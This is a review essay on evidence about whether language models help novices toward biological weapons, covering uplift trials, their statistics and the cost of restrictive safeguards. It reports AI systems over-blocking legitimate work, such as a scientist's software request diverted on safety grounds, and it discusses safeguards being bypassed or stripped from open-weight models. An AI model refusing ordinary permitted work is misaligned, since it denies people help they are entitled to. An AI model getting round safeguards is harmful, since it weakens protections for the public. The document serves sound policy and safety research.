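# Do Language Models Help Non-Experts Do Dangerous Things? The Evidence on Uplift and the Cost of Restricting Access

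## The question and the argument behind it

Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Because those collections include scientific papers and textbooks, the models can explain advanced biology, chemistry and computer security to people who have never studied these subjects. AI companies, governments and scientists disagree about whether this makes it easier for untrained people to cause serious harm, and about how much useful help is worth giving up to prevent it.

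Someone who asks a model how a bacterial toxin damages the gut may be a student revising for an exam, a patient recovering from food poisoning, a pharmacologist working on a treatment or a person who wants to poison somebody. All of them can type the same words, and the model often has no other information about them. Asking why they want to know helps little, because a poisoner can lie. Blocking the question turns away the student, the patient and the pharmacologist, but answering it may help a poisoner.

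The US company Anthropic faced this choice in June 2026, when it released a model named Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model writes. When a classifier detects a guarded topic, the system passes the request to a less capable model, and Fortune (2026) reported that users see a notice when this happens. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and measured about 85% fewer biology-related diversions in its own tests. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now reached Fable 5 far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology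 research and drug development.

### Terms

Knowledge is *dual-use* when it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher who said that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". The overlap is older than AI. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they target, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked everything connected with toxins or pathogens would therefore block a good deal of medical knowledge.

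*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most discussion of language models and these weapons is about biology. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes how the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed over 100 specialists in national security. The experts worried most about biology that could start a pandemic and less about chemical attacks.

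A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers can train a model to refuse, or filter questions and answers, as Anthropic did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also lists leaving sensitive material out of the training data, removing hazardous knowledge after training, and restricting who may use the model.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are published so that anyone can download them and run or alter the model without the developer's servers. After publishing the weights, the developer can no longer reliably add a filter or cut off a suspicious customer, as it could if it had kept them private.

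*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a language model than similar people do without one. It describes people's performance, so a model's own test score does not measure it. Most of the worry concerns *novices*, people with little or no training in the field, although each study defines the term differently. Researchers usually let the comparison group search the web, since a would-be attacker without a language model would still have a search engine. The *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what existing sources already make possible, is what matters for policy.

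### A short history

Most of the evidence dates from the past four years. In 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, by Soice, Rocha and colleagues, described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three small groups of non-scientists spent an hour questioning chatbots about pandemics. They came away alarmed, but the exercise was a demonstration with no comparison group. In 2024 the research institute RAND and the developer OpenAI each ran controlled comparisons on planning tasks, and neither found a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. During 2025 models outscored human experts on several biology *benchmarks* (fixed sets of questions used for scoring), and developers added stronger biological safeguards. According to the magazine article *Bio hazards*, such test results influenced decisions like these.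 The first large trials with novices appeared in February 2026, one using computer-based tasks and the other a real laboratory.

### Five premises

The case for withholding answers rests on five premises:

1. Language models give novices help that they could not in practice get from the internet.
2. That help raises what novices can do in the world, beyond what they can answer or plan on a screen.
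3. Some people want to do serious harm, and lack of that ability is the main thing stopping them.
4. Withholding the answers would stop those people.
5. Withholding the answers prevents more harm than it causes.

The argument depends on all five. A company's filter prevents little if novices learn a great deal from the model but then fail at the laboratory bench, or if they would succeed at the bench but can get the same help from another model. Even a filter that stops an occasional attacker might do more harm than good if it also slows the work of a great many doctors and vaccine researchers.

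Each premise is true only to some degree, though, and people who favour restriction often argue that a low degree is enough when the possible harm is a pandemic. *No More, No Less* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can reveal, makes a version of this argument. It says that the risk in any one conversation may be small, but more than a billion people use language models, so the total risk adds up quickly. This argument relies heavily on premise 3, because the total depends on how many of those people want to hurt others and lack only the knowledge to do it. That can't be worked out from the number of users alone.

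### Who disputes what

Premise 1 comes in a modest and an ambitious version. *No More, No Less* makes the modest claim that although the dangerous information exists elsewhere, a model can explain difficult material to anyone step by step, including people without the education they would once have needed. Anthropic makes the ambitious claim that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the modest version. It found that models substantially improved novices' performance on computer-based tasks that previously only trained people could do. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of that trial, objects that the headline fourfold improvement took novices from about 5% accuracy to about 17%. The novices improved a great deal but still got roughly five in six answers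 wrong.

Premise 2 is currently the most sharply disputed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work for eight weeks in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people handle real cells and chemicals. Four of the 77 with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. Sceptics take this as a sign that *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that is learned by doing and hard to write down, still protects the public.

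Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reject that reading on two grounds. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They write that basic laboratory technique takes weeks to learn while expert judgement takes years, and they think the simplest routes to misuse require only basic technique. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts with RAND and traced part of the failure to bad advice that 2026 models no longer give. That weakens the trial as evidence about current models, but it does not establish that novices using them would succeed. Novices would still have to carry out the better advice in the laboratory, and only another laboratory trial can test whether they can.

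Premise 3 concerns people, so no experiment on models can settle it. Its supporters rely partly on expert opinion. In the survey that Bettelheim and Owens report, 70% of the experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years, and they saw the chief threat in lower barriers for less-skilled groups and states. The more concrete evidence mostly concerns skilled people. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, but such states employ trained scientists. In September 2026 the company disclosed five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved researchers seeking help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic interpreted the cases as a sign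 of dual-use research linked to hostile states, and expressly not as a sign that an attack was near. Such cases are a reason to worry about skilled users, but they provide little evidence about how many unskilled people would attack if they could.

*AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, notes that a fair number of scientists consider existing protections sufficient.

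Much of the disagreement over premise 4 depends on which attacker people have in mind. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis in which cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, while a state programme mostly has to be deterred. On that view, withholding answers works best against the novice described in premises 1 to 3, and only if the novice can't get the answers elsewhere. Open-weight models are the obvious alternative. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests, across all kinds of harm. That figure applies to the model as released, and anyone who downloads the model may modify it. How much this undermines premise 4 depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in the skills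 that matter.

Soice and colleagues suggested that developers remove the most hazardous publications from the training data, a safeguard that would remain in place wherever the model's weights were copied. Their preliminary estimate was that dropping under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk. They accepted that models would then be less useful to the affected fields, but in 2023 they regarded that loss as distant and theoretical. It looks less distant now that Anthropic describes a model that can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give real help to someone developing a treatment.

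That loss falls under premise 5, where working scientists have the most direct complaint. *Over-blocking* means refusing or diverting harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Rob Patro maintains a widely used program for measuring gene activity from sequencing data. On the day Fable 5 came out, he asked it to help rewrite the program in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request on safety grounds and offered him an older model, as he recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026). He was asking for help with software engineering, and only the program's purpose was biological. One researcher's experience cannot show how common such errors are. Tests of other models give a rough idea of the trade-off. Reflection AI found that Beam complied with 81.5% of harmless requests, so it did not give the help requested in nearly one in five.

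Anthropic writes that it expected to frustrate legitimate users but went ahead with the restrictions because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It adds that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, which would have kept it from everyone else too. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology, finds developers split between refusing broad categories of biology and answering more freely at the risk of letting hazardous details through. It treats the central problem as how to refuse precisely the dangerous part without censoring the useful science around it.

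Better filters can narrow the gap, but a virologist and an attacker may need the same answer, and a filter based only on the question can't separate them. Anthropic's plan for professionals is *trusted access*, in which a company checks who its users are and gives approved users answers it withholds from the public. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program already offers life scientists looser biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

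## What uplift means and how it is calculated

The first two premises concern how large uplift is, in on-screen tasks and then in laboratory work. Researchers measure it with *human uplift studies*, in which they usually assign people at random to work with or without a model, as in a drug trial. Random assignment tends to even out differences in talent and motivation. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

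The gap need not be positive. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Paskov and colleagues call the name "human uplift study" a misnomer because not every study finds that people do better with AI.

### Differences, ratios and odds

Write p₁ for the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ for the share who succeed without it. Studies compare the two shares in three ways:

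- percentage-point difference = p₁ − p₀
- risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with a model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The difference is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, where "risk" means probability, is 2, so people with the model are twice as likely to succeed. Odds are successes divided by failures, which gives 20/80, or 0.25, with the model and 10/90, or about 0.11, without it. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 2.25.

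When success is rare in both groups, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost equal. As success becomes more common, the difference between them grows, and the odds ratio always makes the effect look larger. Researchers report odds ratios anyway because the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from a government body that tests AI models, gives an odds ratio of 4.7 for non-experts who used models to write a laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. What 4.7 means in practice depends on how many people succeed without help:

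| Success without the model | Odds | Odds × 4.7 | Success with the model | Difference | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.247 | about 20% | 15 points | about 4 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.175 | about 54% | 34 points | about 2.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 4.7 | about 82% | 32 points | about 1.6 |

(To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus themselves.)

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* used these odds to say that models make success "almost five times more likely". That would be correct only if hardly anyone with the internet alone had managed the task. The article also said that the institute had tested the capability in a real laboratory, but the participants wrote instructions, and the institute tested a selection of protocols in the laboratory to check its scoring.

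Scientists make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues report a fourfold improvement. The exact figure is 4.16, and the interval they give with it is for an odds ratio. But accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that the standard measure of uplift be performance with AI divided by performance without it. This ratio is easy to understand and works for both test scores and success rates. It fails when nobody succeeds without the model, because the denominator is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made something newly possible and needs the closest scrutiny. In a small study the flag could easily be a false alarm, because even if none of ten people succeeds unaided, the true unaided success rate could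 be as high as about 26%.

A ratio is also a poor measure of how dangerous anyone has become. If 200 people attempt a task and a model raises their success rate from 5% to 20%, the ratio is four and about 30 more of them succeed. If it raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, the ratio is still four, but on average fewer than one additional person succeeds. The percentage-point difference is usually more useful for decisions about public safety, since it can be multiplied by an estimate of how many people will try.

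A small ratio, by contrast, can understate uplift when a project has several steps. If a person gets each of five steps right half the time and a model raises this to 80%, the ratio for each step is only 1.6, but the chance of getting all five right rises from about 3% to about 33%, more than tenfold. Unlike in this example, real steps are not independent, and people can usually try again after a failure. Even so, modest uplift on one task is weak evidence of modest uplift on a whole project.

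### How certain the figures are

Every study observes a limited number of people, so luck affects its result. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repeated studies. For the protocol-writing result, the interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9. Starting from 20% success, this corresponds to a wide range of success rates with the model, from about 41% to 66%. Because the whole interval is above 1, luck alone is unlikely to explain the advantage, and researchers call such a result statistically significant. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect, but may also be compatible with a large one.

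A 95% *credible interval* comes from Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with explicit starting assumptions. If those assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside the interval. Many people mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in their laboratory trial and estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

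*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on how many people take part and how often they succeed. With 100 people in each group, a standard test would miss a true doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10% roughly three times in four, but would almost never miss a doubling from 40% to 80%. Very hard tasks therefore make trials uninformative. Hong and colleagues had this problem when few of their novices finished.

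Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety researchers should worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm, which is the usual priority in behavioural science. They recommend deciding in advance the smallest uplift that would be worrying, for example fivefold, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. When a study finds no significant difference, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set beforehand. Ruling out such an effect is a much stronger basis for calling a model safe than failing to find a difference. Fivefold is a poor threshold for easier tasks, because if more than 20% of people succeed without help, even a 100% success rate with the model would be less than a fivefold increase.

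### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

A model's benchmark score does not measure whether people ask the model the right questions, recognise a bad answer and can act on a good one. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model alone, as well as the two groups of people, to find out what the human contributes.

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison and found that the models alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the models alone scored about 60%, while novices using models scored 42%. On a molecular biology test, the figures were 49% and 25%. The novices were poor at *elicitation*, which means getting the best help a model can give. Uplift could therefore rise quickly if people learned to use existing models well.

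The pattern did not hold on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A person using a model can therefore do better or worse than the model's benchmark score suggests.

### Choices that change the answer

Two careful studies of the same model can report different amounts of uplift because their designers made different choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, lists many of these choices, based on interviews with people who have run uplift studies.

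Studies differ in whom they count as a novice. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own reports that they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had backgrounds in English or philosophy, while others had science backgrounds and could program. Attackers don't volunteer for trials, so every study uses stand-ins whose motives and skills may differ from theirs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns against relying on AI company employees, who may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that a representative group is probably impossible and recommends recording each participant's background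 in detail.

The comparison group matters just as much. Ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers, so an "internet only" group takes some effort to arrange. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search setting without AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. They also stopped both groups from messaging anyone or posting questions on forums. A real novice could ask a forum, so a model may look more useful in a trial where nothing else can answer questions. Cheating makes the model look less useful, because the comparison group gets some of its help. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people in a drug trial can rarely get the drug on their own, whereas anyone can open a chatbot at home. Some researchers let participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty, so that they can exclude those participants' data.

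Even under identical rules, results can differ if researchers supply different materials. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. Novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a statistically similar result. The researchers suspect that the models' usual advantage came from finding the literature, which was unnecessary in this task. They also report that they accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and that models sometimes refused to help, so their explanation remains a guess.

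Researchers who want to measure the help people get from the product as sold leave its safeguards on. Removing them comes closer to measuring what the model could provide if somebody got past the protections. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. But removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals also reduces the model's ability somewhat.

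Developers can also change a model during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens partway through a three-month study, the result combines data from different versions of the model.

Training people to use AI can raise the measured uplift considerably. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used such tools, and perhaps much more among the same people six months later. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before dividing them into groups. Training both groups makes the comparison more reliable, because a course given only to the model users might also teach them some biology.

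The time participants are given also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions. Slow learners can fail under a short limit, although an attacker may have months. Participants may also be less persistent than a determined attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests bonuses for reaching milestones to narrow this gap, but bonuses also give people a reason to cheat.

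Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as success. The UK AI Security Institute scored written protocols, while Hong and colleagues required living cells, correct DNA and working virus particles. Many people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* considered planning on paper "highly dubious" as a stand-in for a realistic threat. A finished product is more convincing evidence, but when almost nobody finishes, the results don't show who nearly succeeded and who never started. Researchers can count the steps each person completes instead, but completing the early steps is of little use to someone who can't complete the last one.

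Outsiders often can't tell which choices a developer made. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that companies' reports on their models often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project.

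### Why a trial may come out too low or too high

Several of these choices lower the measured uplift. Participants who use a model badly get less help than it could give. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the model users never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Even a trial that is accurate about the model it tested can understate what novices can do by the time the results come out, because people are becoming more practised, outside developers build tools on top of a model for months after its release, and the models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do, and novices are the most likely to write such questions.

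Other choices can push the measured uplift up. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, simplified some tasks and let participants work on them separately. An attacker would have to find a laboratory, buy the materials without attracting attention and join the steps into one project. If a novice can't do the early steps, good advice about the later ones makes no difference, and the uplift measured in the trial disappears. The trial could also understate uplift if models are especially good at helping people set up a laboratory, which it did not test. It clearly overstates how much novices could achieve in total, with or without a model.

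Participants' expectations can also affect measured uplift, because they know whether they have a model and there is no placebo chatbot. Someone who believes that AI will help may try harder, and someone in the internet-only group may give up sooner. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can treat this effect either as an error to remove or as part of how people really use AI. The second view makes sense for predicting behaviour, but it means that uplift depends partly on what people believe about AI.

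### Regular trials to check the benchmarks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published lessons from Hong and colleagues' trial, which one of its researchers helped to run. Developers could once help rule out serious risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, so METR sees a need for trials, but a trial takes too long to fit into a product launch. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running.

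METR therefore proposes a separate series of trials, roughly one every six months, each covering several models. The trials would show how benchmark scores relate to real performance, and developers would keep using benchmarks for models released in between. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest formalizing this with a statistical model that predicts uplift from a set of benchmark scores. New human trials would be run as spot checks or when predicted uplift crosses a danger threshold. The idea is sensible, but two trials a year would provide very few data points to fit the model, and the relationship would shift as people got better at using AI.

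A trial can cost less than a benchmark. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, while METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, cost $2.9 million and $0.4 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, which they can't do with a trial. But METR argues that models overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, after which a benchmark no longer helps to rule out danger. It thinks the shortage of people who can organise trials is a bigger obstacle than money, since this one took four people more than a year. It expects trials with teams of experts working on new designs to be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

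METR also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Filters take months to build, and using them early gives developers time to reduce the number of harmless scientific questions the filters block. The plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, so METR limits it to releases where this is possible, which excludes open-weight models.

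## Do chatbots give novices knowledge the internet does not?

Premise 1 concerns what novices can find out and write down before they enter a laboratory. Some researchers test it by asking novices hard biology questions with known answers. Others have novices write a plan or laboratory protocol, then judge whether it could work. Novices using 2025 models answered far more questions correctly than novices with only the internet. The evidence on plans is mixed, and the largest study found no meaningful advantage in biology.

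### The first studies

The 2023 class that Soice and colleagues described included instructors as well as students. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risks, so they knew roughly what to ask. Within an hour, the chatbots had directed them to the published papers the researchers thought an expert would have picked, but had also missed a serious technical obstacle. Participants could also use search engines, and there was no comparison group, so the class can't show how much the chatbots added.

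In a controlled RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three play attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Specialists in biology and security then scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30, and those without averaged 3.52. Chance could easily explain the gap. If chatbots made no difference, about 64% of such studies would still produce a gap at least this large (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to support an effective attack.

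Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. RAND compared eight plans with four, which is too few to support such a general statement. It also suggested that each main team include someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with language models, so these teams were not novices. Two extra teams with little experience of either had chatbots and still produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans in the exercise. No similar team worked without a chatbot, so these two might have done even worse without one.

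The safeguards also affected the result. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but its users lost time coaxing answers out of it and checking them. The result may therefore understate what the models could have provided without safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.25 points for students and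 0.88 for biologists, and completeness by 0.41 points for students and 0.82 for biologists.

None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that with so few participants the study could detect only very large effects. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may partly explain their larger gains. The completeness scores are also hard to interpret because models tend to write down everything relevant, while people searching the web often leave out details they have found.

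These experiments could not rule out moderate uplift, and both used models that are now far out of date. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2025) judged research on access to information and planning to be at an early stage. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reaches a very different assessment from RAND's 2024 report, and argues that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. It relies on examples of what models will explain, which show that a model has relevant knowledge, but not how much better its users would do than people with a search engine.

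### Plans and protocols written with newer models

In 2025 Anthropic ran small trials in which novices drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with its Claude models and some with only the internet. In March it reported mild uplift, but even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. In May it published results for two newer models. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to a summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues note that these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Opus 4 under stricter safety rules.

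A ratio of 2.53 is possible only if the internet-only group averaged less than 40% of the available marks, because nobody can score more than 100%. The groups had eight to ten people each, so one or two unusually able participants could have changed the averages considerably. A company can reasonably use the trials to decide whether to take precautions, but they give only a rough estimate of uplift.

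In a narrower test, the UK AI Security Institute asked people to write virology protocols and scored each out of ten, with a score below five meaning that at least one essential component was missing. The odds ratio of 4.7 in favour of people with models is stronger support for premise 1 than an exam score, because a person could take a protocol into a laboratory and follow it. But the study covers only one procedure, and someone who has never done the work can fail even with a feasible protocol.

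Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran the largest planning study, which had 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For biology, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have a life sciences degree. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they doubted that beginners could act on a model's advice.

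One group planned for six hours with a search engine and no language model. A second group used an unreleased Amazon model from the start. A third began with the search engine, then spent four hours on another day improving their plans with the model. Sixty-seven specialists rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model, and staff removed phrases that might have revealed its use.

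The study therefore measured whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. The researchers called uplift "material" only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant gain on the same measure, and each gain was at least a tenth of the measure's scale. The model met this standard only for radiological weapons, and biology was the area of least concern. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test.

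The model may still have helped with the biology plans, because a gain counted only if it appeared in both comparisons. The first compared plans written from scratch by 49 people with the model and 90 without it, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The other comparison gave the model an advantage, because the revised plans had also benefited from four more hours of work, but the biology plans still did not improve enough to meet the standard.

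The ratings also show that good explanations may do little to improve a plan's chance of success. Specialists judged that in 19% of the biology cases the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. Yet the technical specialists gave the average biology plan written with the model only a 7% chance of delivering the weapon, while specialists in terrorist operations gave it 25%. Nobody could test either estimate, and the gap between them shows how much these scores depend on who is judging.

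The UK institute and Amazon may have reached different results partly because they set different tasks. A protocol is a technical document with a defined purpose, and models' training data includes many like it. An attack plan also involves obtaining materials, avoiding detection and fitting many stages together, and a weakness in any of these lowers the overall rating. The studies also used different models and different criteria for uplift. Together, the results suggest that models help novices much more with well-defined technical writing than with a whole project.

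### Hard questions with known answers

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed study of question answering, testing novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Comparing each person's results across the two conditions reduces the influence of differences in ability. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks. Each usually did one task, either with models or without.

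Participants had up to 90 minutes for most of the written questions, four to six hours for the hardest ones, and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with models could consult several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. They did better on seven of the eight sets. The overall odds ratio of 4.16 has a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but it conceals large differences between tasks:

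| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test: solving problems in virology experiments | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test: practical questions about working with pathogens | 10% | 41% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark: the coding task with the largest gain | 17% | 78% |
| Long-Form Virology: a multi-step design task with the key paper supplied | 58% | 53% |

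On another of the coding tasks, nobody in either group scored at all.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post, objects that even with models the novices averaged only about 17%. Part of the reason is strict marking, so the score is not comparable to 17% on a school exam. In the two question sets at the top of the table, each question lists several statements, and a participant scores zero unless they select every correct one and no others. Someone guessing at random would be right one time in 16 with four statements, and about one time in 1,000 with ten. Even experts, with the internet but no models, scored only 22% on the virology test and 31% on the pathogen test. When Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, people with models still did better than those without.

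The objection still matters for judging danger, because one wrong answer can make an experiment fail, however hard the question was. The novices were also poor at recognising their mistakes. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet-only group. Models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers but left them badly overconfident. Someone planning a real experiment this way would act on many wrong answers without realising they were wrong.

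Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results. The exception was a molecular biology test, where experts scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%. The comparison is not quite fair, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had up to 90. Extra time can't be the whole explanation, since novices without models had just as long and scored only 5% on the virology test. But the extra time is a reason to be cautious about saying a chatbot turns a novice into an expert.

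The small number of participants is a more serious limitation. The written results cover about 200 questions but only ten people, some of whom had experience testing language models. Ten other people might have used the models much better or much worse. The participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, which may have limited their effort.

*Novice Uplift?* also objects that only the long virology task was clearly dual-use, and that this task showed no benefit from models. This understates the relevance of the other tasks, because somebody working with a dangerous virus would need the same problem-solving skills as a vaccine researcher. But the objection is fair when applied to the researchers' claims about safeguards. They report that about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that safeguards do little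 to prevent misuse. If most of the questions looked harmless, however, the safeguards would have had little to block.

### How the models compare with experts

The Virology Capabilities Test has been influential because it covers knowledge that scientists usually acquire through practice. Its questions, some of which include images, are about what has gone wrong in a complicated laboratory procedure or what to do next, and textbooks often do not contain the answers. In 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

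Other tests show the same trend. The UK AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. In relative terms, the best models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022, passed them in 2024, and scored about 60% above them by late 2025, or roughly 61% correct. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the best models did up to 90% better than the experts. They were less reliable on longer work, and still struggled to complete a DNA design task from beginning to end.

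These scores show that anyone who can ask the right question can get expert-level answers. A novice in a study can copy that question into the chatbot, but one working on a real project must first notice that something is wrong and describe it accurately. Studies based on prepared questions may therefore overstate how much models would help with a project. But poor elicitation makes the same studies understate what the models could offer.

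### Does it matter if the information is already public?

A common objection to restricting models is that it protects nothing, because they learned their biology from published sources. Mouton and colleagues found some troubling answers in their chat records but judged that most matched information easily available online. One team told the researchers that a chatbot saved time, but that a paper could supply 90% of what the team needed. OpenAI likewise found that participants could locate papers with step-by-step information about dangerous organisms more easily than it had expected.

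RAND's best-scoring plan also supports the objection. It came from a team that was skilled at using language models but had no biology background. The researchers attributed the plan's biological quality to the team's careful reading of academic papers rather than to the chatbot. Fewer specialists scored this plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Still, the team showed that some untrained people can learn a good deal from public sources if they are patient and read well.

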